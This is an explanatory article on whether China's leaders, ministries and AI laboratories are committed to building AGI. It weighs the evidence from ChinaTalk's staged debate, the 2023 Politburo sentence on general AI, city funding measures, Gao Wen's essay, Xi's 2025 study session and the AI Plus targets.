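# Is China committed to building AGI? The believer and skeptic positions and their evidence

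## What the question means and who disagrees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across essentially all cognitive tasks. Several American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, aim to build it and say it may be only years away. Since about 2024, American officials, AI companies and China specialists have disagreed over whether China's leaders and companies also believe that human-level or superhuman AI is near, and whether they are committing money, chips and political attention to it. In the field's slang, the question is whether China is "AGI-pilled".

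The question is about China's intent. The test scores of Chinese models are weak evidence of it, because a country can be far behind while trying hard to build AGI, or nearly level without pursuing AGI in particular.

### Where the American claim came from

Talk of an AI race is older than the argument about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The article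 argues that the race story has served companies that want government contracts and lighter regulation, but grants that some of the people who tell it believe it. The story could still be right about what Beijing wants, whatever the motives of the people telling it.

Those early warnings covered AI in general, including surveillance, weapons and market share. The AGI version is narrower and relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Researchers and industry experts believe that the first company to master this could gain a lead no one else can close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, which holds that if China builds AGI first, the balance of power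 between the two countries will reverse. Key Biden administration officials shared this logic, and it later became a key rationale for American export controls on advanced AI chips.

It also became a reason not to slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he keeps hearing the argument that America must slow AI development but cannot unless China does, and that China won't. The last step is a claim about Chinese intentions, and many of the people who made it to Thompson first told him that they were not China experts.

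### ChinaTalk's staged debate

The best-known attempt to test the assumption directly is *Is China AGI-Pilled?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published on 2 April 2025. By then the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, was warning of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI was claiming that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The piece is a Platonic dialogue between a Believer, who insists that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts China's focus and urgency. A skeptic in this sense may be quite sure that AGI is possible.

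Later writers tend to work from the definition of "AGI-pilled" in a footnote to the debate, whether or not they cite it. To be AGI-pilled is to believe that AI systems able to surpass humans in essentially all relevant cognitive domains are possible in principle, will probably arrive "within years rather than decades", and therefore justify large-scale investment. ChinaTalk counts OpenAI and Anthropic as AGI-pilled by that standard.

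The two voices argue over four questions: whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the top laboratories think it feasible and imminent, whether investors are putting serious money into it, and whether DeepSeek marks a turning point. (DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American observers in early 2025.)

The Believer points to a decade of high-level attention to AI among policymakers and to the Politburo's use of the term AGI in 2023. The Skeptic answers that enthusiasm for AI does not imply enthusiasm for AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI". The industry ministry did include AGI in a funding round, but it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots and asked for data centres of only 1,024 chips.

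The Believer does much better on the laboratories. The founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax had all named AGI as their aim, and MiniMax's founder had compared the pursuit of it to the Long March. The Skeptic can only reply that others disagreed, including Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, and that ambition does not sway investors. The Skeptic wins the argument about money fairly easily. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese start-up was valued above $3.3 billion when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The Believer cites a Bank of China programme worth a trillion yuan over five years, but the Skeptic notes that it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

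DeepSeek's founder met both the premier and Xi Jinping within weeks of the company's success. The Believer sees this as serious state recognition. The Skeptic observes that hardware makers got the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting, and that the programme the government promoted afterwards was AI Plus, which aims to spread existing AI through the economy.

Twice in the debate, the two sides explain the same fact differently and neither refutes the other. The first fact is that no one in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer attributes this to American export controls. The Skeptic says that China had enough chips for several such clusters, but they were scattered because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. The second is a vice-premier's statement that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which the Skeptic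 takes as policy and the Believer as diplomacy. Much of the later literature still hasn't resolved these two disagreements.

ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, most firmly on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no moonshot project or central push. In its view, the Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed the conversation. It also warned that the debate was a snapshot of early 2025, and that if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their tone in public, that could signal a real shift. The same writers wrote both sides, so the debate is only one newsletter's careful weighing of public evidence.

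### Four claims in one word

"AGI-pilled" packs together at least four beliefs, and a person can hold some without the rest:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It is near, a matter of years.
3. Whoever gets it first gains a decisive advantage, one that latecomers cannot undo.
4. It deserves resources ahead of other goals.

ChinaTalk's definition covers the first two claims and a mild form of the fourth. It omits the third, which gives believers a reason to race. Someone who expects AGI in five years but sees little harm in coming second has little reason to rush. Chan finds roughly this attitude among Chinese researchers. At a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone else has shown that it works. Not all Americans accept the third claim either. Matt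 Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that he doubts it, and that people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to accept.

The first claim is comparatively easy to support. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese thinkers who worry about AI wiping out humanity must believe in transformative AI, or they would have nothing to worry about. That is reasonable, but it shows only that they think transformative AI is possible. It is little evidence of when they expect it and no evidence of how much money is budgeted for it.

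The fourth claim causes a different confusion because some writers define "AGI-pilled" by belief and others by action. Thompson defines it by whether a country's government and laboratories are devoting significant capital and computing power to building a machine smarter than human experts. A founder who fully believes in AGI but cannot raise the money would be AGI-pilled by ChinaTalk's definition but not by Thompson's.

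The meaning of "AGI" also varies. Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That is a lower bar than surpassing people at everything, so it is much easier to expect soon. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) shares the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. If the impression is right, the companies accept the first claim and perhaps the second, but have little interest in the idea behind the third, a machine so far beyond human ability that its owner dominates everyone else.

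### Who "China" is

Zilan Qian argues in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that before asking how AGI-pilled China is, one should ask what "AGI" means and who "China" refers to. One of her examples is a Shanghai bar that calls itself the AGI Bar and jokes that it is "all about bubbles". Her main subject is a wiki called "Way to AGI", which has drawn over two million visitors and consists mostly of advice on making money from chatbots. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, so counting how often the term appears would overstate the community's interest in AGI.

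At least seven sets of people could be "China" here:

- The top leadership, meaning Xi and the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the head of the Communist Party. They set priorities and seldom speak about AI in detail.
- The ministries and regulators, which turn priorities into funding rounds, standards and licences.
- Local governments. Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui have all run AGI programmes of their own, and Anhui has offered subsidies to projects that settle there.
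- AI laboratories such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (also Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax.
- Large internet companies, chiefly Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. They have far more money than the laboratories, and existing businesses to look after.
- Investors, from venture capitalists to state banks.
- The armed forces. ChinaTalk's two voices barely touch on them: military need comes up once, as another reason why the state might pay for chips.

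State-funded research institutes can belong to more than one group on this list. Beijing's city government and two national ministries back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for instance, and its director is an academic who wants to build human-like general agents. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI a certainty, while Baidu's has said that the most powerful AI at the time was "far from AGI".

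They also talk to one another, which makes their statements harder to interpret. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes scientists at state-backed laboratories who justify AGI research by "creatively interpreting" the AI Plus programme. Such proposals show both what the scientists want and what they think officials will pay for, which may differ.

Two of Thompson's interviewees appear to disagree but could both be right, because one is talking about Chinese firms and the other about China's political leadership. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that the firms are more AGI-pilled than most people believe, and he cites the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Sheehan says that Americans fit each new advance into a story that ends in AGI, and that China's political leadership does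 not. Chorzempa adds that the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, so he is not claiming that they think first place is decisive. An official in Washington who hears "Chinese firms are AGI-pilled" and concludes that Beijing is racing for an unbeatable lead has confused the firms with the government, and belief in AGI with the belief that first place is decisive.

### How the Party-state speaks

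Companies give interviews and publish accounts, while the leadership mostly produces texts, some of which carry more authority than others. The Party does not officially rank these texts, but readers can rank them roughly by who backs each one.

Xi's speeches and the readouts of Politburo meetings rank highest. A readout is the official summary of a closed meeting. It is often the only public record of what the leaders said, and it may cover a subject in a single sentence. Next are the documents that direct the whole bureaucracy. The five-year plan follows proposals from the Party's Central Committee and goes to the national legislature for approval. The State Council issues "opinions", which despite the name are instructions to ministries and provinces. Its AI Plus opinions of August 2025 set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Ministry notices and local measures rank below these, but they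 are useful because they show how officials interpreted their instructions and what they agreed to fund.

Commentary is harder to rank because the weight of an article depends on its author, even in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, and *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), its theory journal. A speech by Xi reprinted in *Qiushi* carries Xi's authority, while an essay by a computer scientist carries roughly the scientist's own. Foreign ministry spokesmen and newspapers such as *China Daily* and *Global Times* are the weakest evidence of what the leadership believes, because so much of what they publish is rebuttal. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026 both newspapers attacked American executives' calls to slow AI development as a scheme to preserve US dominance.

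The most authoritative texts are usually the vaguest, so analysts interpret brief statements from top leaders using more detailed lower-level sources, and they choose different ones. ChinaTalk's Skeptic interprets the Politburo's 2023 mention of AGI through a later *People's Daily* article, arguing that Party media customarily clarify big announcements. The Believer prefers to use local governments' AGI programmes. Both methods are legitimate, but neither can prove what the Politburo meant.

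Specialists also disagree about how much weight to give particular texts. In November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, while jacquesthibs notes that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Two months earlier, the minister of state security had published an article on the dangers of runaway AI. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official's account is some evidence, but it comes from a single source in a rival government, and outsiders cannot check the conversations it describes.

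Even an authoritative five-year plan is poor evidence of what China can already do, though it is decent evidence of what the leadership wants. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Western observers mistake ambitions in central policy documents for existing capabilities.

### Who holds which view in late 2026

Sheehan's view of the leadership is close to the skeptic position. He thinks Xi sees AI as a technology that enables a huge range of industries, and that the leadership has not concluded that AGI is the goal.

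Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says China's technology leaders talk openly about reaching AGI, but Beijing does not focus on it. He says a change in Beijing's position would show in its policies on chip imports, centralised computing and open models. In May 2026, on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he still thought it was hard to call the contest a race because the United States and China have different goals.

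Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She sees scientists and companies pushing for AGI from below, taking a slower route through robots and the physical world, and gradually gaining influence with top leaders.

Chorzempa thinks that most observers underrate how seriously Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement.

Among believers, the fullest case that the Chinese state is committed to building AGI is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Johnson calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners and treats the spread of AI through the economy as the other half of the same strategy.

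William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study research institutes more than speeches. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. If so, an observer who looks only for giant clusters of chips could miss part of the effort.

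These people disagree much less about the companies than about the leadership. Chan, Qian, Chorzempa and Johnson all accept that important Chinese firms say they are pursuing AGI, but Qian reports that many AI governance researchers in China think only DeepSeek, and perhaps Z.ai, are really pursuing it. The sharpest disagreement is between Johnson, who thinks the Party has already made AGI a national goal, and Sheehan and Chan, who think the government wants AI to be useful.

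Thompson's article of 24 September 2026 is the nearest thing to a survey of the field, though he did not poll experts or count votes. He spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, and arranged their answers under seven questions. He found that several experts had long insisted that China was not AGI-pilled, and that this certainty "is weakening". One of those he meant was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who said in December 2025 that, "thank god", China did not strike him as that AGI-pilled.

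Thompson gives two reasons for the change. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder was devoted to building AGI, and Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on AI that could govern its own improvement. He weighs these against China's shortage of computing power and the uncertainty over whether its government sees AI as central to geopolitical power, as America's does. Both reasons for the change concern companies and researchers, so the skeptic view has weakened mainly where it was already weakest. ChinaTalk's Believer had quoted four founders on AGI in April 2025. Sheehan, the expert Thompson quotes at most length on the leadership, has only partly changed his view. Thompson's heading for that interview describes China as treating AI as one of many important bets, alongside cars and energy. Sheehan says in the interview that AI is now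 "far and away the technology they care the most about", but he still does not think that the leadership has AGI in mind.

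## The 2023 Politburo sentence on "general artificial intelligence"

On 28 April 2023, Xi Jinping chaired one of the Politburo's quarterly meetings on the economy. In the readout's one sentence on AI, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), foster an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Believers still cite the sentence as an endorsement of AGI by China's top leaders.

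AI was a minor item at the meeting. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), opens with the economy and the recovery from COVID-19. The AI sentence ends a passage on industrial policy, which Irene and Westgarth translate in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. The passage first calls for breakthroughs in industries where China is weak and for self-reliance in science and technology, then for charging stations, energy storage and better power grids to support electric vehicles. The AI sentence contains no target, deadline or sum of money. Its main verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), occurs twice, once for developing the technology and once for guarding against its risks.

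According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, this was the first Politburo statement to mention AGI. Irene and Westgarth add that it was apparently also the first statement attributed to Xi to do so. Lower-level officials had used the term for years. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an opinion piece on who bears criminal responsibility for "AGI robots", and in 2021 Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park". The Politburo's use of an existing term shows that the subject had gained importance, but not that the term had taken on a more ambitious meaning.

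ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, was the obvious reason for its rise. Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime had already launched rivals. That month, China's internet regulator drafted rules requiring a security assessment before companies released such products to the public, out of concern about political subversion, violence and pornography. "Preventing risks" could mean little more than controlling what chatbots write. It could also include the danger of losing control of a very capable machine, but the sentence doesn't have to be read that way.

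### One term, two meanings

Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. In its weaker sense, the term means a system that can handle many kinds of task, such as a large language model that can both translate a letter and write code. If the Politburo meant this, it was telling officials to take the technology behind ChatGPT seriously. In the stronger sense, it was telling them to help build a machine that could match people at essentially everything. That would show that China's leaders thought AGI possible and worth pursuing, but not that they expected it soon or thought the first country to get it would dominate the rest.

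Chinese writers knew that "general AI" was ambiguous. According to *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步* ("The development and governance of general AI must go together"), a late 2023 article on Huanqiu, the *Global Times* website, the media and the public use the term to mean AI that can handle many tasks. Specialists use it to mean a system that reaches or exceeds the human level in every respect, which they also call strong AI or super AI. The article recommends encouraging the first and strictly guarding against the second. A Chinese official could therefore have fully supported "general AI" while rejecting AGI in the American sense.

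In the spring of 2023, people often used "general artificial intelligence" for things they could already build. In a Peking University memo written two weeks before the Politburo met, Zhang (2023) complained that general AI needed so much computing power and data that independent programmers could not get practical experience with it. He asked for a shared national platform and said that a country as large as China needed people who were building general AI models. His complaint makes little sense if general AI meant a machine that no one knew how to make. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), from a provincial research institute in Guangdong, likewise discusses the development of "general artificial intelligence based on ChatGPT" and what it meant for the province.

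The stronger meaning was also in use, sometimes alongside very ordinary expectations. On the day of the meeting, the Chinese stockbroker Zheshang Securities published a note to investors, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) ("What is worth noting in the Politburo meeting?"), which defined the term as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do. It then recommended seven sectors to watch, including smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. A Tsinghua University text on large models, *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), puts "true" general AI perhaps ten or twenty years away. The word "true" suggests that the plain term was already being used for something less.

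ChinaTalk's Believer argues that since everyone was talking about AGI after ChatGPT, the leaders must at least have discussed human-level intelligence. Perhaps they did, but when many Chinese specialists talked about AGI, they meant ChatGPT and how to catch up with it. The Skeptic replies that the Politburo's term need not mean AGI "in the sense of 'superintelligence'". That definition of AGI is too demanding, because a machine could match people without far exceeding them. The Politburo could therefore have meant AGI even if it did not mean superintelligence.

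Usage has since become somewhat clearer. In a *People's Daily* dialogue of January 2026, Peng and Zeng (2026) distinguish general AI from super AI and describe the two as arousing quite different feelings. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), opens by describing companies that are racing to develop "artificial general intelligence" and aiming for superintelligence beyond it. It would be a mistake to read this later distinction into the Politburo's sentence of April 2023.

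### The *People's Daily* article

Skeptics prefer to interpret the Politburo's sentence using an article that *People's Daily* published a couple of months later. Its title repeated the Politburo's words about attaching importance to the development of general AI, and ChinaTalk reports that the article referred directly to the meeting. The Skeptic points out that the article contrasts general AI with specialised AI and describes general AI as still in its "early stages".

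The passage that Chan reproduces in Chinese does contrast general AI with specialised AI, which can complete only specific tasks using a particular set of algorithms. But its definition of general AI goes well beyond versatility. General AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能), and it can generalise as a person does. The Chinese text uses two set phrases for this: *ju yi fan san* (举一反三), to infer three things from one, and *chulei pangtong* (触类旁通), to understand something new through its likeness to something familiar. The article's example is a system that takes in and combines text, images and speech. When faced with a new task, it quickly "thinks of" related things it has done before and applies what it knows to solve the problem creatively.

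The *People's Daily* article is a problem for the skeptics. ChinaTalk's Skeptic summarises it as being about systems that can do multiple tasks, which leaves out both the human-like generalisation and the equation with strong AI. Chan quotes the equation in full but still treats the article as describing "general-purpose AI", without explaining why the newspaper would call that strong. The late-2023 Huanqiu article lists "strong AI" as another name for AGI in the specialists' sense, so a Chinese reader could reasonably have taken *People's Daily* to mean AGI in that sense.

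The passage offers the believer little more support, though. The example describes a machine that learns flexibly from several kinds of data, but it doesn't require the machine to match people at everything, and the passage doesn't forecast when such a machine will arrive. Heide reports that *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, quoted the Politburo sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition also describes something between a good chatbot and AGI. Most likely, the Party's newspapers meant an AI that could generalise as humans do, saw ChatGPT as a first step towards it, and took no position on how far development would go.

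The benefits they expected were modest. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) describes a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June 2023 that is probably the same article. The commentary named office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology as fields that stood to benefit. Someone who expected a machine equal to a human expert within a few years would probably have promised more. The commentary included a lack of compute-in-memory chips, which process data where they store it, among the obstacles, and listed intellectual property, privacy and online fraud as risks. It also said that general AI would drive a new wave of technological revolution and industrial transformation, which is very close to what Xi says about AI in general.

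### What ministries and cities paid for

Officials' spending gives a clearer idea of what the Politburo's vague instruction meant in practice. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran a funding round that listed AGI beside humanoid robots and the metaverse, the virtual world that the technology industry had previously been excited about. According to ChinaTalk, the round's data centres of 1,024 chips were due by 2025, when American companies were building clusters roughly a hundred times as large.

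The list suggests that the ministry saw general AI as one promising future industry among several. It is weaker evidence about how strongly the ministry believed in AGI, because a ministry can give small grants to a technology it takes very seriously. But no one could train a leading model at the scale the ministry asked for, so the funding round was not a bid to reach AGI first.

Beijing's city government did more. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, it issued measures to promote general AI and a plan for industry partnerships, which Heide analyses in detail. The city called the need for computing power "urgent" and proposed a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to pool and subsidise it. Local teams building large models would apparently get priority. If that was not enough, the city would seek more computing power from neighbouring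 Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine founding members, was to supply training data, and the city also planned a data marketplace and a platform for crowdsourced labelling.

Some of the measures would suit a company that wanted to build AGI. The city promised to support research on reasoning, AI agents and alternatives to the current ways of building general systems. It also wanted more work on "intent alignment", meaning getting models to do what their users intend, which was then a central topic at the leading Western laboratories. The firmest requirement, a political one, was that models with "social mobilisation capabilities", which could sway public opinion on a large scale, would have to pass a security assessment.

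Heide concludes that China was moving towards the kind of AI that DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing. Chan finds that the Beijing measures use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the usual support for computing, data, models and applications. Both are right, because Beijing had decided to subsidise large models, and a company building them needs much the same chips and data whether it is aiming for AGI or a better customer-service bot. ChinaTalk's Skeptic grants that local measures of this kind, in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, were the first Chinese policies to focus on general-purpose AI. But the uses they emphasised were healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars.

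The largest funding plan also came from a city that gave the term less prominence than Beijing did. A mid-2023 survey of local policies, Huanqiu's *人工智能产业布局提速* ("AI industry planning speeds up"), reports that Shenzhen planned a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion. The title of Shenzhen's plan uses only the term "artificial intelligence", and the city released the plan with a list of municipal uses for the technology. Shanghai put its support into a policy on private investment. It offered private firms vouchers for rented computing power and storage, and encouraged government departments to rent privately built computing capacity for language models, digital maps and the metaverse. Measuring commitment to AGI by searching for *tongyong rengong zhineng* would therefore turn up Beijing's measures but could miss Shenzhen's much larger sum. The experts in the survey worried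 that cities would all invest at once and build the same things.

Some national officials expected a great deal from the new models. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, suggested in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution" and change labour, production and the world economy, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He was predicting much more than better office software. His claim concerns the technology's effect on industry, and the title of his speech describes collaboration between people and machines as an important direction for AI.

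### Gao Wen and "strong AI"

The believer's best later text is *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Gao Wen on page 9 of *People's Daily* on 24 February 2025. Gao runs Pengcheng Laboratory, which partners with Huawei and is on the US government's trade blacklist, and he had once briefed Xi on AI. As ChinaTalk's Believer quotes him, Gao wrote that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The essay's subtitle is about understanding Xi's expositions on AI, which gives it more standing than an ordinary opinion piece by a scientist.

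The Chinese text, which appears on the technology site Laoyaoba, is less dramatic than the two quotations, which together suggest that China must reach strong AI before its rivals. In the sentence about great-power competition, the "commanding height" is AI as a whole (*rengong zhineng*). Gao then writes that whoever gains the initiative in AI will have more say on the international stage. This is a stronger claim about rivalry than skeptics usually allow, but much weaker than claiming that the leader can never be caught. His next paragraph is about upgrading Chinese manufacturing. In the remarks Gao quotes at the start, Xi calls AI a strategic technology and mentions neither general nor strong AI.

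The phrase about weak and strong AI is harder to dismiss. It may mean little more than the shift from specialised to general systems, since *People's Daily* had treated strong and general AI as the same thing in 2023. Mei's *加快发展新一代人工智能 赢得全球科技竞争主动权* ("Speed up the development of new-generation AI and win the initiative in global technological competition") later described models such as DeepSeek's as already moving AI "from specialised to general". Even on the stronger reading, a transitional phase can last five years or fifty. The essay also committed no money and bound no ministry to act, and its writer heads a laboratory that benefits when the state considers AI important. Still, the essay shows that by early 2025 a scientist with access to Xi could write in the Party's main newspaper that strong AI was on the way.

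### What the term alone can prove

Specialists in China do not agree on what "general artificial intelligence" means. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), Liu finds no consistent definition in the technical literature and much exaggeration in promotional writing, and warns policymakers to weigh such claims carefully. A 2026 article in a Chinese computing journal, *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, still begins with the competing definitions, then argues that China should aim chiefly for "trustworthy and usable AI", with specialised systems developed alongside AGI in data centres.

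When *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in an official text, it shows that someone wanted to support broad AI of the ChatGPT kind. To infer a belief in AGI, a reader also needs the document to include a description of human-level ability, a date for reaching it, or spending that would make no sense without that belief. The Politburo sentence includes none of these, and the *People's Daily* article gives only a partial description of human-level ability.

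The phrase's absence from an official text is slightly better evidence than its presence. A text that uses the phrase may or may not mean AGI, but one that leaves it out is probably not calling for AGI, unless it does so under another name. The Politburo held its equivalent economic meeting in April 2025, two years after the 2023 sentence, and the industrial passage of Xinhua's readout called for faster work on AI Plus without mentioning general AI. That favours the skeptics a little, although a readout with room for only one clause on AI has to leave out almost everything.

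## The state's AI plans, from 2017 to the current five-year plan

The Chinese government's longer texts on AI could include the goal, date and budget that the Politburo's sentence left out. Two analysts have reached opposite conclusions about them. Johnson argues that AGI has moved since 2017 "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal", and that the State Council wrote AGI-linked targets into its AI Plus opinions. Chan wrote in February 2026 that AI Plus makes no direct reference to AGI. The Chinese text shows who is right about the wording, but it may not settle what the leadership wants.

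### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, lists Beijing's goals for 2030 as an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. The research "megaproject" that accompanied the plan was worth roughly $300 million. That is far too little to fund a lead in AGI, but it is weak evidence about what officials believed, because the idea that AGI might come from enormous data centres was not yet widespread in 2017.

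The plan mentions general AI once, in a list of topics for theoretical research that includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). Johnson treats this as proof that the Party's idea of the AI frontier has always included AGI. He also cites the plan's reference to AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But in machine learning, generalisation usually means performing well on data that a system has not seen before, which is also a requirement for narrow systems such as spam filters. Later in the same article, Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term for AGI by name, which his own quotation from the plan contradicts.

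The plan's funding for the mathematics of general AI is some evidence that its drafters thought AGI was possible, if they meant AGI in the American sense. But this is one research topic among many, and the 2030 goal concerns industry and national standing.

### Xi's study session of April 2025

About every six weeks, the Politburo holds a study session where an outside expert lectures on a single subject and Xi then gives a speech. Two of these sessions have been about AI. At the first, in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones" and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory and methods. Johnson says the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. Johnson's reading is hard to test, because a leader could say the same about almost any science he wanted to encourage.

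The second session took place on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET has translated in full, gives Xi's main instructions in its headline: be self-reliant, be "strongly oriented toward applications", and develop AI in an orderly way. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and for a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and foundational software. He wanted companies to lead innovation, supported by measures including tax policy, government procurement and shared computing infrastructure. He gave no deadline or sum of money, and he did not mention AGI, general-purpose AI or superintelligence.

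Believers rely on the phrase *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* (占领先机、赢得优势). Johnson translates it as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and reads it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. "Decisive" evokes the American idea that whoever builds AGI first can never be caught, but *xianji* is closer to an early opening or a head start. CSET translates the phrase as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". Xi wanted China to get ahead in AI, but the phrase doesn't suggest that he thought a lead would be permanent or that the contest was about AGI.

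Xi's silence about AGI doesn't show, as skeptics might argue, that he had no interest in it. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments, Helen Toner of CSET points out that the readout also omits generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. Yet Xi plainly knew about chatbots, having met DeepSeek's founder that February. The Politburo's choice of lecturer is slightly better evidence for the skeptics. Zheng Nanning is a machine-learning researcher of an older school who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and Toner infers that the leaders had no special interest in the newest developments.

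The other contributors to the collection were divided. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI, without racing to AGI. She noted that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing worked to make computing power and data easier to get and did not put its key resources behind a few AGI champions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought China's leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, partly because they increasingly sensed that Washington meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. "Game on for AI supremacy," he wrote. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

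Loke's reading best fits what Xi asked officials to do. Triolo may be right about what worried the leadership, but Xi's remedy was Chinese chips and software, which the country would need for factory robots as much as for AGI.

Xi also told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, say Chinese leaders had not previously called AI's risks unprecedented. If Xi meant the dangers of very powerful systems, he must have thought such systems possible. But he named no particular risk, and Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the dangers of the most advanced models.

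### AI Plus and its targets

Four months later, the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into instructions for every ministry and province. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) lists six fields into which they are to integrate AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The target penetration rate for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

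These are the numbers that Johnson calls AGI-linked. The Chinese text of the opinions lists the devices as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables, so China could get much of the way to 90% by replacing old phones. The State Council did not say whether the percentage refers to people, households or companies, which gives officials some freedom in deciding when they have met the target. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is a much bigger undertaking than the State Council's target.

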